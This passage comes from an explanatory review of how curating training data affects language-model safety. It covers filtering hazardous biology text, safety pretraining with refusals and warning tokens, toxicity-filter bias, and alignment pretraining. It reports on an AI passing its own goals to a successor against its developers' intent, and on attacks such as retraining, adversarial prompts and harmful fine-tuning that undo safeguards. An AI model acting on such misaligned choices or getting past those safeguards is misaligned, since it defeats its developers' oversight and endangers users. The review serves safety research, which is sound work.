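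That fits the earlier evidence that post-training mostly suppresses what a model has learned. Later training can uncover suppressed knowledge, but a model trained on filtered data has to learn it from scratch. The protection is still limited, because O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not many, and that anyone able to run a hundred could probably run thousands more. They think good training text would be harder to obtain, since the WMDP benchmarks and their datasets cost more than $200,000 to produce, though nobody knows how much such text an attacker would need.

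A filtered model can also use information from its prompt that it never learned in training. The researchers had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking made models much worse at using it, and combining circuit breaking with filtering gave the best protection overall, but no combination held up when a model was both retrained and given the relevant text.

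For a model that runs only on its developer's servers, this weakness could be useful. The developer could give vetted biologists access to a database of sensitive papers and withhold it from everyone else. Post-training suppression leaves the knowledge in the model, so the developer has to stop every unvetted user from extracting it.

O'Brien and colleagues also had a language model write incorrect versions of the target papers and mixed these into the midtraining data. They expected a model trained on false information to be harder to retrain than one that only lacked the correct information. The false papers brought no clear improvement over filtering alone, and on several tests they even raised the models' scores on the target questions. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

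### Rewriting harmful text and adding refusals

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used all four operations to reduce harmful behaviour more generally. A language model and a small classifier each scored web documents from 0 to 5 for harm, and the researchers kept the higher score.

They had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite documents that scored from 1 to 3 in safer forms, such as lectures and podcasts, which produced about 100 billion tokens. In one example, the caption of a postcard showing a lynching becomes a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynchings were. The original caption names the town and the year, but the opening of the conversation, which is all the paper prints, mentions neither. Rewriting can therefore lose facts as well as change the tone.

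The researchers turned the worst documents, which scored 4 or 5, into dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other refuses and explains why. They then had the same language model turn these dialogues into articles about the ethics involved, which they call moral education.

Finally, they labelled harmful text by inserting a special token at random positions amounting to 5 percent of the passage. When the finished model writes, a search procedure considers several possible continuations at each step and discards the half in which this token is most likely to come next.

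The models had 1.7 billion parameters and went through almost identical instruction and safety training after pretraining. They all then refused nearly every harmful request in standard tests. The differences appeared after the researchers fine-tuned the models on school math problems, an example of benign fine-tuning.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
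| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest documents | 43.8% |
| Safest documents and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning tokens | About 8% |

Keeping only the safest text made the model slightly worse than leaving the corpus unchanged. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful text can't learn how to respond to it. They credit moral education with the largest gain, but their figures show a fall of 8.5 points for refusals and only 5.1 for moral education. Each step also builds on the ones before it, so adding the same data in a different order might change the size of each fall.

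The warning token worked much better when the researchers introduced it in pretraining. When they introduced it only in fine-tuning, about 30 percent of harmful requests succeeded after the mathematics training. But pretraining alone doesn't explain the low figure in the table. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the token is much less effective without the special search. That search adds computation every time someone uses the model.

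The data also made the base model safer before any post-training. Harmful prompts succeeded 44 percent of the time with the standard model and 11 percent with the safety-pretrained one, and the two models scored similarly on general benchmarks. The paper is less consistent about needless refusals. Its introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness, but its test on 300 harmless requests that looked harmful found no such loss.

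### Knowledge and tendencies

Removing harmful data made models more resistant in one of these experiments and slightly less resistant in the other. O'Brien and colleagues think the results differ because the kinds of harm differ. A precise scientific fact appears in a small share of documents, and a model can't easily produce it without having been trained on it. Being rude or going along with a harmful request requires no particular fact, and a model can learn to do either from many kinds of text. If they are right, training on examples of bad behavior may help a model control its tendencies, but training on dangerous knowledge would only be a drawback.

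They checked this by testing one of Maini and colleagues' filtered models against its unfiltered counterpart. The filtered model was only slightly harder to retrain into complying with harmful requests, and it was considerably more vulnerable to one type of misleading prompt. Circuit breaking helped both models. These results support the explanation only weakly because they come from one pair of small models. The two projects also differed in model size, subject and testing method, and any of these differences could have contributed to the contrasting results.

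The distinction still gives developers a reasonable starting point. They could remove detailed technical material on weapons, where a few documents contain the dangerous information, and keep most offensive language in labelled or rewritten form.

Some dangerous knowledge may be hard to remove because a model can infer it from harmless text. Li and colleagues tested this with an invented world of drugs and their effects. In this world, a warning that a drug causes heart failure is acceptable, but telling someone which drug to use to cause it is harmful. They trained models with 135 million parameters on different versions of the data and then fine-tuned them on a harmless task.

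When the researchers removed the harmful statements but kept the warnings, the model still gave harmful answers 43.2 percent of the time. It had learned from safe examples to work backwards from an effect to a drug, and could do the same with the warnings. Rewriting the harmful statements as cautions instead of removing them led to a higher rate, 62.0 percent. Removing both the harmful statements and the warnings brought the rate close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5 to 53.9 percent.

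The invented world makes this inference unusually easy, because reversing a warning gives the harmful answer. Real technical knowledge may require many steps that the remaining text doesn't supply, which would help explain why removal worked in *Deep Ignorance*.

### Training a model to check its own text

Li and colleagues propose a different kind of labelling, called safety reflection pretraining. They split each document into passages of up to about 100 words, use a small classifier to assess each one, and insert a short verdict after it. The verdict is either safe or unsafe, and includes the type of harm if there is one. They add the end-of-text token after an unsafe verdict, so the model learns to stop after writing something harmful. These verdicts always come after the text they refer to, whereas Maini and colleagues' warning tokens can appear before it.

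In the invented world, this method reduced harmful answers after fine-tuning to 2.2 percent, with 75.0 percent accuracy on safe questions. The researchers then trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of real web text, adding verdicts in both pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. It recognised 91.2 percent of unsafe answers, compared with 80.4 percent for a model given verdicts only in fine-tuning, but it also raised slightly more false alarms. The gap narrowed in larger models, up to 4 billion parameters, which suggests that bigger models need fewer examples to learn the same judgement.

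This is closer to suppression than to removal, because the model keeps the harmful knowledge and learns to interrupt itself. Its durability depends on who controls the model. When the developer mixed a few safety examples into a customer's fine-tuning data and prompted the model to begin with a verdict, no harmful requests succeeded after benign fine-tuning, and 7.0 percent succeeded after deliberately harmful fine-tuning. Without those two measures, the rates rose to 20.8 and 79.5 percent. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can omit both measures, so the method currently protects open-weight models much less than removing the knowledge does.

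### What toxicity filters lose

Filtering out offensive language takes finer judgement than filtering by a list of scientific terms, and the mistakes are unevenly distributed. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large corpus of web pages. They removed documents whose toxicity score from Perspective API exceeded a threshold, then measured how often at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt was toxic.

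| Treatment | Documents kept | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 44% | 87% |
| Remove scores above 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% |
| Remove scores above 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% |
| Remove scores above 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% |
| Keep all documents, check outputs | 100% | 5% | 31% |

Filtering the corpus clearly reduced toxicity, which confirms that some of it comes from the training text. But checking the unfiltered model's output with a separate classifier reduced toxicity more than removing 78 percent of the documents did. The model made up to four attempts at each continuation and returned the first one that the classifier rated very unlikely to be toxic, or the best of the four if none qualified. Combining output checking with the strictest corpus filter worked better than either alone, with toxicity rates of 1 percent for harmless prompts and 8 percent for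 toxic ones.

The thresholds had to be low because little of C4 is openly offensive. Only 0.6 percent of its documents score 0.5 or more, while a threshold of 0.2 removes 15 percent of all its documents. If the scores are accurate probabilities, four out of five documents that score 0.2 are harmless.

Toxicity classifiers are biased against text that mentions minority groups or uses African American English, so these harmless documents are not a random sample. A word such as "gay" can raise a document's score because it is common in the abusive comments that the classifiers learned from. Welbl and colleagues found that reducing toxicity made models worse at predicting ordinary text, and that the loss was greater for text by and about marginalised groups. A model could therefore become worse at writing about these groups, even positively. Human raters agreed that the treated models were less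 toxic on average, but they often disagreed with the classifier when it gave one of those models' outputs a high score.

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found a similar loss with other methods of reducing toxicity, including ones that steer a model as it generates text. They trace it to misleading correlations in the datasets of toxic language. A corpus filter that relies on the same datasets will probably have the same problem, and a reward model that penalises toxicity could too. Output checking can be adjusted or switched off later, but a model would need more training to learn dialect writing that a filter had removed from its corpus.

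*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that filtering toxic text out of the training data made models generate less of it, but also made them worse at identifying it. This is a serious drawback for models that moderate comments or judge other models' answers.

### False statements in clean text

Filtering the training data cannot remove all of a model's false statements, because a model invents some facts, such as the birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' example, even when its corpus contains no errors. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) showed that well-calibrated models invent such facts at a rate close to the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data.

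This implies that filtering could sometimes make the problem worse. If a filter removed 9 percent of documents at random, about 16 percent of the facts that had appeared in exactly two documents would appear in only one, leaving the model with less evidence for them. Adding independent accounts of a fact has the opposite effect, but no developer can do that for every little-known person's birthday.

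Kalai and Vempala conclude that pretrained models may need post-training to reduce these invented facts. Their result applies to calibrated models, and post-training can change a model's probabilities so that it declines to answer instead of guessing. Removing false pages from the training data keeps the model from copying their errors, but it doesn't stop the model from guessing where the data has gaps, so later training has to address that.

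### Fine-tuning on a small curated set

A developer can also curate text without rebuilding the corpus. Solaiman and Dennison (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 on just 80 questions and answers in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*. PALMS corrects a model by choosing its training text, like the other methods in this section, but it starts from a finished base model, as RLHF does.

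The researchers, then at OpenAI, first chose eight sensitive categories and described how the model should respond to each. On human appearance, for example, it should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty and treat attractiveness as subjective. They wrote 70 questions on broad topics and 10 on subjects where early versions had done badly, such as "What makes a person beautiful?" A professional writer answered each question in 40 to 340 words.

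The models ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Human evaluators, who did not know which model wrote each answer, rated the fine-tuned models closer to the intended positions than the originals, and Perspective API gave them lower toxicity scores. The effect was strongest in the largest models. Fine-tuning on 100 well-written extracts from books and Wikipedia helped less, so the improvement didn't come only from better prose. Most scores on general abilities stayed within 1 percent of the original model's.

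The test was narrow, with five questions in each category, all aimed at known weaknesses. The fine-tuning also replaced some biases with others. The largest original model most often associated Muslims with the word "Brotherhood", a reference to Islamism, while the fine-tuned version most often associated them with "Heterosexual". Some of the smaller fine-tuned models still referred to terrorism. Solaiman and Dennison acknowledge that the positions they chose reflect an American viewpoint, so a small dataset makes it easier to see the same questions about whose values count but doesn't settle them.

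The method is supervised fine-tuning, so the evidence on suppression also applies. Training on eighty answers can change which of its existing behaviors a large model uses, but it is unlikely to remove what the model learned from hundreds of billions of tokens.

### What corrections cost

Filtering itself can take little computation. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their most computationally intensive version took 0.83 percent as much as training the model. About half of that went on generating examples for the classifier, which wouldn't need repeating for a larger model. Processing the corpus takes the same amount of computation whatever the new model's size, so that amount should shrink relative to training as models grow.

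For a small model, a more elaborate process can take a lot of computation compared with training. By the usual approximation, a language model needs two operations per parameter to read or write a token and six to train on it. At that rate, having an 8-billion-parameter model write 100 billion tokens, as Maini and colleagues did, takes about a quarter of the computation needed to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens. Having a 7-billion-parameter model score all 600 billion tokens would take about 1.4 times as much computation as the training. O'Brien and colleagues avoided scoring every document with a model by first using a list of terms to clear most of them.

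The larger cost is retraining, which is needed when a developer wants to correct a model that already exists. Training O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter model took roughly 360 petaflop/s-days. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together took 65 for the largest InstructGPT model, which is about 25 times bigger. Each filtered model needed about five days on 128 high-end processors, and the contract for all the project's pretraining runs cost $476,000. A developer who already plans to train a new model pays extra only for the filtering, so corpus correction makes most sense before a planned run.

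Fine-tuning is also easier to revise than corpus filtering. Solaiman and Dennison evaluated their first model, added examples where it was weak and trained it again. If a corpus filter turns out to have removed useful medical papers, the developer can supply them in the prompt or in later training, but fully undoing the filter's effect means repeating the pretraining. Li and colleagues suggest adding safety verdicts only to the later part of the corpus, which would shorten both the data preparation and any repeated pretraining, but they haven't tested this.

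Correcting the data still requires human labour. Perspective API learned from comments that people had rated for toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier relied on papers that experts had sorted, with extra labels from a language model. Maini and colleagues used a language model to supply the labels for their classifier, which saves money but passes on that model's standard for what is harmful.

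Some of this work is distressing. In January 2023, TIME reported that workers in Kenya had labelled descriptions of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse for OpenAI through an outsourcing company, and took home less than $2 an hour. Their labels helped build a classifier that could check ChatGPT's outputs and remove toxic text from future training data. Either approach can therefore use such labels, and replacing RLHF with filtering wouldn't spare people from reading this material.

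### What developers have disclosed

Large developers filter their training data for harmful content. O'Brien and colleagues list public statements to that effect from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic in 2025. None gave precise details of what the company removed, how it did so, how much text was involved or how it measured success.

OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. According to the model card, OpenAI filtered harmful content from the pretraining data, especially content related to biosecurity, and reused filters developed for GPT-4o. The same month, Anthropic published an experiment in which it removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons before pretraining. The resulting model scored lower on tests of harmful knowledge, and its scores on other tests changed little.

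Without more detail, outsiders can't tell how much of a commercial model's caution comes from missing knowledge and how much from refusal training. Researchers can fine-tune an open-weight model and see what it can then answer, but if a model is available only through a company's servers, they depend on the access the company gives them.

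## Which works better when the two are compared directly?

In theory, filtering the corpus and training on ratings can produce exactly the same outputs. This follows from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, though the derivation is not a published result. Any real difference between the two approaches must therefore come from something the ideal case leaves out.

### The ideal case

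Suppose a base model completes "The moon is" with "cold" 60 percent of the time, "bright" 30 percent and "hollow" 10 percent. A developer filters out every page that calls the moon hollow and trains a new model that learns the remaining text perfectly. The new model writes "cold" two-thirds of the time and "bright" one-third.

RLHF can reach the same probabilities. The best policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by e^(r/β) and rescales the results. If the reward is 0 for "cold" and "bright" and minus infinity for "hollow", the factors are 1, 1 and 0, and rescaling again gives two-thirds and one-third. With A as the set of acceptable answers and p as the base model's distribution, both methods lead to

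$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{p(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y'\in A}p(y'\mid x)}\qquad\text{for } y\in A$$

and to a probability of zero for everything else. Conditional training has the same ideal result. If the labels are right, the passages marked as good have exactly this distribution, so a model that has learned them perfectly will reproduce it when asked for good text.

The formula is undefined for prompts that the filtered corpus doesn't cover. If the filter has removed every page with a question like "Who built the tunnels inside the moon?", the formula gives zero divided by zero. The filtered model will still answer, and it may treat the question like one about the tunnels under London and name an engineer. An RLHF model starts from a base model that was trained on such pages, including some where people correct the premise, and the reward can make that correction more common if the RLHF training prompts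 include similar questions, but not otherwise.

An RLHF model and a filtered model can produce the same outputs even though only the RLHF model has learned the false claim.

Scoring errors matter more in RLHF than in filtering. Suppose a classifier misses one in ten of the false pages, and the missed pages make up 1.1 percent of the filtered corpus. A model trained on that corpus repeats the false claim about 1.1 percent of the time, and so does an RLHF model whose reward simply bans whatever the classifier catches. But reward models give graded scores, and if one scores the missed claims 2 points above the true statements, perhaps because raters found them exciting, then at β = 0.5 the best policy multiplies their odds by e⁴, or about 55, and repeats the false claim 38 percent of the time. Filtering can't amplify an error this way because it doesn't push the model towards text that scores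 well.

Real models also don't learn perfectly. Corpus correction affects every step of pretraining, while RLHF adjusts a finished model in comparatively few steps, and we can't determine from the formula which gets closer to the ideal.

### Five ways to use scores in pretraining

Korbak and colleagues compared several methods in 2023 by pretraining models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.32 billion tokens. They assigned each model one of three tasks: avoiding offensive language, avoiding revealing personal information, or writing Python code that follows the language's official style guide.

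For each goal, a program scored every sentence or line of the training text. One program classified toxicity, another searched for details such as email addresses and phone numbers, and the third checked code style. The paper calls this pretraining with human feedback, but the programs were used in place of human raters.

The researchers used the scores in five ways:

- Filtering dropped documents with a low average score and repeated the others to keep the number of training tokens the same.
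- Conditional training marked each sentence or line, rather than each document, as good or bad.
- Unlikelihood training raised the probability of good sentences as usual but lowered the probability of each token in a bad one.
- Reward-weighted regression kept the ordinary loss but multiplied it by e^(R/β), where R is the sentence's score.
- Advantage-weighted regression did the same after subtracting a prediction of the score.

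In the ideal case, reward-weighted regression leads to the same distribution as RLHF. Weighting a sentence by e^(R/β) has the same effect as putting that many copies of it in the corpus, and RLHF's best policy multiplies the sentence's probability by the same factor. The two methods can still perform very differently in real training. In the experiments, both weighted methods improved the scores only slightly and made the models noticeably less capable.

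Conditional training did best overall. The researchers had each model write 4,096 short texts without a prompt and scored them with the same programs used in training. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 with standard pretraining and 0.0011 with conditional training, about 13 times lower. The score was still falling when training ended.

Filtering competed closely with conditional training and beat it on code style. However, it reduced general ability, which the researchers measured mainly by KL divergence from GPT-3 or, for code, from a related programming model. This loss was the largest of any method on personal information and code. Conditional training matched standard pretraining on most language benchmarks, but filtering did at least as well on programming problems.

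The researchers also had InstructGPT write prompts designed to provoke bad outputs, using the most successful prompts from earlier rounds as examples. After ten rounds, the models with conditional training still scored much lower than the standard ones for toxicity and personal information, by up to a factor of ten. But their scores kept rising with each round, so a more persistent attacker would probably have provoked worse outputs.

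These results share a weakness with InstructGPT's preference results, because any blind spot in the scoring programs would affect both the training and the test.

### Early and late feedback

Korbak and colleagues then tested whether a model could catch up if it received feedback only late in training. They took standard models that had completed 50 or 90 percent of pretraining and continued training them with each of the five methods for roughly as many tokens as remained. None matched the model pretrained with conditional training from the start.

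The average score for personal information was 0.0013 with conditional training throughout, 0.0018 when feedback began halfway and 0.0023 when it began after 90 percent of training. Hostile prompts also drew bad output more easily from the models with late feedback. On personal information, the model with early feedback took ten rounds of these prompts to reach a score that a late-feedback model reached after one.

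The paper gives the length of the shorter late run as 300 million tokens in one place, 330 million in another and 3.3 billion in a third. The 3.3 billion must be a mistake, because that is the size of the whole corpus. The paper also describes early feedback as two to three times as effective on personal information, although its figures, 0.0023 and 0.0013, differ by a factor of only about 1.8.

These results favour correcting the data early, but the experiment changed both when labelling began and how much labelled text was used. The model with labels throughout was trained on about ten times as much labelled text as the one in the shorter late run, so its advantage may have come from the extra labelled text rather than from learning good habits before bad ones. The researchers conclude that the amount of feedback is closely tied to the result. They also note that even 10 percent of the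 training budget is generous, since the fine-tuning projects they cite used between 0.1 and 1.6 percent.

The comparison also doesn't include RLHF. The researchers tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out of the paper because its results weren't competitive with supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning may work poorly for these tasks, or it may be hard to get working on such small models. The published results show that early labelling beat late labelling, which is narrower than the paper's recommendation to build human preferences into pretraining.

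The method may work in much larger models. Korbak and colleagues mention Google's PaLM 2, whose developers reported good results on toxicity after labelling only a fraction of the pretraining data.

### When safety data should begin

Developers can also add corrective text partway through pretraining. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, using the data from *Safety Pretraining*, which includes rewritten web pages, refusals and warning tokens.

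Each model had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. Training began with only safe text and switched to the mixture with corrective data after 0, 20, 60 or 100 percent of the tokens. The 100 percent model never switched, so it represents filtering alone. All the models then went through the same instruction training, which included safety examples, followed by fine-tuning on school mathematics.

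Under ordinary sampling, the base models that switched after 20 or 60 percent of pretraining gave the fewest harmful answers, and the one trained only on safe text gave the most. Switching partway through also worked best after instruction training. After the mathematics fine-tuning, the model that switched at 20 percent was the safest. The shared post-training therefore didn't erase the effects of the different corpora.

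The best time to switch changed when the models used the search that avoids text likely to lead to a warning token. Switching at 0 percent then gave the safest answers in ordinary tests. The search relies on a strong association between the token and harmful text, and a model that sees the token throughout pretraining has longer to learn that association. But against prompts whose endings were optimised to break a model's safety training, switching at 20 or 60 percent worked better, even with the search.

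Adding the corrective data didn't make the models less capable. The model trained with it from the start averaged 37.2 percent accuracy on seven general tests, compared with 36.1 percent for the model trained only on safe text. It also answered 12.7 percent of trivia questions correctly, compared with 6.0 percent for the safe-text model. Perhaps the rewritten pages preserved facts that filtering removed, although the researchers credit the general quality of the synthetic text.

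Sam and colleagues hypothesize that a model may benefit from learning ordinary language before it learns about safety. A model that switches earlier also trains on more corrective data. The model that switched at 20 percent trained on the mixture for 480 billion tokens, compared with 240 billion for the one that switched at 60 percent. But quantity alone can't explain the results under ordinary sampling, because the model with the most corrective data wasn't the safest.

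The weak result for plain filtering fits Maini and colleagues' earlier finding but doesn't independently confirm it, because the two teams overlap and used the same data. The variation reported under ordinary sampling comes from generating answers repeatedly, not from repeating the pretraining, so the ranking of the 0, 20 and 60 percent models could change if they were pretrained again.

### Text about well-behaved AI

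Adding text to the training data worked much better than removing it in a study of how text about AI affects a model's behavior. The web contains many stories and articles in which an AI deceives people or seizes power. A model trained to predict such text might behave similarly when a prompt describes it as an AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, then midtraining them on 50 billion.

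The test had 4,174 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from articles and textbook chapters about AI safety. Each describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can pass on either the developers' goals or its own. The researchers call the second choice misaligned, meaning it goes against what the developers intended.

The researchers trained one model on the original corpus. For another, they removed documents that mentioned AI, about 9 percent of the total, and repeated other documents to replace them. They trained other models on the original corpus plus synthetic documents that showed AIs choosing well or badly in situations like those in the test. The synthetic documents made up about 1 percent of the text.

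All the models then received the same SFT and DPO, based on the Olmo 3 recipe. The DPO comparisons were largely synthetic, so this tests preference training but not new human ratings. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action on the questions from articles. After post-training, the prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

| Text about AI | Base model | After SFT and DPO |
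|---|---|---|
| Original corpus | 44.7% | 33.5% |
| AI text removed | 30.9% | 27.7% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9.2% | 9.3% |
| Good examples added in midtraining | 6.0% | 13.8% |
| Good examples added at the very end | 0.9% | 9.4% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 50.8% | 20.9% |
| Bad examples added in midtraining | 67.2% | 42.3% |
| Bad examples added at the very end | 73.5% | 42.6% |

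Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped far more. The good examples lowered the base model's rate from 45 to 9 percent. After post-training, the rate was still 9 percent with them, compared with 34 percent without them. Combining them with filtering lowered the rate after post-training only slightly further, to 7.3 percent.

A model that chose at random would score 50 percent, so the original base model only slightly preferred the better action. The base model with bad examples throughout scored about 50 percent, which is weak evidence that it had learned to prefer bad behaviour. The 67 and 74 percent scores of the models that saw bad examples late are much stronger evidence of such a preference.

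### How fair the comparison was

On these questions, adding good examples had a much larger effect than post-training. For the model trained on the original corpus, SFT and DPO lowered the rate by only 11 points, and part of that drop came from the wording of the prompt. When the prompt just called the model an AI assistant, which was closer to the base model's prompt, the rate after post-training was 41.0 percent.

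But the two corrections had different targets. The researchers wrote thousands of documents for each article question, describing similar situations and the right choice. The safety data in post-training mostly dealt with toxic language and requests for dangerous help. Tice and colleagues say this mismatch complicates a direct comparison. Preference training on the same kinds of situation might have closed much of the gap.

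Results from other models also indicate that a low rate of misaligned choices doesn't require training on the researchers' synthetic documents. With the same prompt, the finished OLMo 2 model with 7 billion parameters chose the misaligned action 7.7 percent of the time, and OLMo 3 did so 13.3 percent of the time. Neither was trained on those documents. Their pretraining and post-training both differed from those of the models in the experiment, so we can't tell what made their rates low.

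The good examples did help with new questions, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions. The researchers wrote no documents for the questions drawn from textbooks, yet adding good examples throughout lowered the base model's rate on these from 40 to 6 percent. After post-training, the rate was 31 percent without the good examples and 7 percent with them.

The effect had limits. Stories about kind and reliable AI characters improved the scores much less than documents about specific decisions did. The good examples also barely changed the models' general personality scores, and they didn't prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated tasks.

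The two-choice format is another limitation. Picking the better of two described actions is easier than noticing a bad option while carrying out a long task, and a model that does the first may not do the second. Tice and colleagues used this format because their models were too weak for more realistic tests. They also included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions in midtraining so that the models would understand the format.

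Models trained with added good examples scored somewhat lower on general ability. Average accuracy on seven tests was 49 percent for the original model after post-training, 45 percent with good examples throughout and 47 percent with good examples only at the end. The model with good examples throughout had the largest losses, falling from 66 to 55 percent on a test of everyday physical reasoning and from 85 to 74 percent on an easy science test. The researchers couldn't afford to repeat the runs, at about $35,000 per model, so they don't know how much of the difference was due to chance.

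### Correcting data without starting again

Late additions matter because they avoid full retraining, the main expense of correcting a corpus. Tice and colleagues added good examples at the very end by training the finished base model on another billion tokens, half from synthetic documents and half from repeated midtraining text. That is less than 0.2 percent of the base model's training tokens and about a quarter of the number used in SFT. After post-training, this model's rate was nearly the same as that of the model that had seen ten times as many good examples throughout pretraining.

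This makes the choice between the two approaches less stark. A developer who discovers a fault in a finished base model can train it on additional documents and then carry out post-training as planned. This training uses the ordinary next-token loss, and the documents don't have to look like conversations. However, it adds desirable text without removing any, so it can't replace filtering when the aim is to keep a model from learning dangerous facts.

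It's less clear whether late additions are as good as early ones. In base models, the latest additions had the largest effect. After post-training, when no prompt described the model, including good examples throughout worked slightly better than adding them at the end (13.2 versus 15.2 percent, where lower is better). Adding them only in midtraining did worse than either, at 24.2 percent. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which uses synthetic documents to make Llama 3.1 8B more compassionate, mentions that a model may more readily remember what it learned last, but that examples spread through pretraining may have a more lasting influence.

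*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) tests the approach on larger models, namely 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models and GLM-4.5-Air. It varies the amount of midtraining from 1 million to 1 billion tokens, mixing synthetic documents with an equal amount of ordinary midtraining text. The models then go through further training, so the experiment can show whether the synthetic documents still have an effect afterward.

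Tice and colleagues also tested whether later training would undo the corrections. They fine-tuned their post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, and the models made misaligned choices about as often as they had before this extra training. Ji and colleagues' theory predicts a return towards pretrained behaviour, but even the model trained on the original corpus showed none. Good examples in pretraining therefore kept their advantage, but the experiment doesn't show that their effects last longer than those of post-training, because both persisted.

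### Toxic text that makes correction easier

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found a case where bad text in the corpus improved the finished model. This makes the choice between correcting the data and correcting the model less simple. They pretrained models with 1 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of C4, a fairly clean collection of web pages, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its abusive content, in amounts from zero to 25 percent of the total.

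The researchers gave each model 3,000 prompts from each of two toxicity tests, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, and scored the continuations from 0 to 100 with Perspective API. They then tried several corrections, including steering and DPO. Steering moves the model's internal state away from a direction associated with toxic text as the model writes. The DPO data came from UltraFeedback, a collection of comparisons judged by AI.

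| Correction | ToxiGen: clean data | ToxiGen: 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: clean data | RealToxicityPrompts: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

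Without correction, the model trained partly on 4chan text was clearly more toxic than the model trained on clean data. After every correction, it was less toxic. The difference was small with SFT but large with DPO, which hardly changed the clean model. Steering worked best with 10 percent 4chan text, while SFT and DPO worked about equally well with 10 and 15 percent. Beyond that, toxicity after correction rose again.

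Li and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the directions that represent different features, since a network has to represent more features than it has dimensions. In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, the direction for a rare kind of sequence overlapped more with the others, and adding more examples of it reduced the overlap. If toxicity works the same way, its direction will overlap more with other features in a model that has seen little toxic text, so pushing that model away from toxicity will disturb those features too.

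Measurements inside the larger models give this some support. Probes of individual attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of a text, were on average only about one percentage point better at recognising toxic text in the model with 25 percent 4chan data than in the clean one, but a group of heads did considerably better. Steering acts on just the 30 selected heads, so a few very good ones could matter more than the average.

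The corrections also affected how well the models predicted ordinary text. DPO raised next-token loss by similar amounts, to 2.71 for the clean model and 2.73 for the 4chan one. Strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss from 2.62 to 3.23, but the clean model's only from 2.60 to 2.88, which makes the very low ToxiGen score of 2.6 less impressive. Weak steering had little effect on either model's loss and still left the 4chan model less toxic.

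The paper also compares labelling the corpus with post-training. The labelling method put a sentence before each passage stating whether the passage was toxic, then prompted the finished model for non-toxic text. On ToxiGen, labelling scored 19.0, much better than DPO on the clean model. On RealToxicityPrompts, the two scored almost the same, at 30.1 and 29.7. DPO on the 4chan model scored worse than labelling on ToxiGen but far better on RealToxicityPrompts, so neither approach won consistently.

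These models were small and were trained on very little text by current standards. Li and colleagues trained each version twice, which guards against some chance effects. They say developers would have to find the best share of toxic text by experiment. The benefit also appears only with some correction. When the researchers searched for prompt endings that would make the uncorrected models comply with harmful requests, they succeeded about 80 percent of the time with both. Strong steering lowered this to 46 percent for the clean model and 38.5 percent for the 4chan model.

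### Do the results conflict?

The results for base models mostly agree. Bad text made them worse in Li's and Tice's experiments, and filtering or labelling it made them better in Korbak's. After post-training, the results appear to conflict. Filtering AI text gave Tice's model a modest advantage, with a rate of 28 percent compared with 34 percent, but Li's filtered model was more toxic than one trained on 4chan text.

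Tice and colleagues found a similar reversal. Before post-training, the model with bad examples throughout did worse than the model trained on the original corpus. Afterwards, it chose the misaligned action 21 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the other model. It even did better than the filtered model. Tice and colleagues suggest the same explanation as Li and colleagues, that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

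Timing may explain why this didn't happen with the late additions. The models trained on bad examples only in midtraining or at the very end still had rates of 42 to 43 percent after post-training. They were trained on about a tenth as many bad examples as the model that ended at 21 percent, so a larger amount of bad text can't explain their higher rates. Li and colleagues mixed 4chan posts into the whole of pretraining, which is closer to the case that turned out well. A model trained on bad examples early has time to learn what distinguishes them and then trains on much more text of other kinds, while a model trained on them last starts post-training having just learned the bad behaviour.

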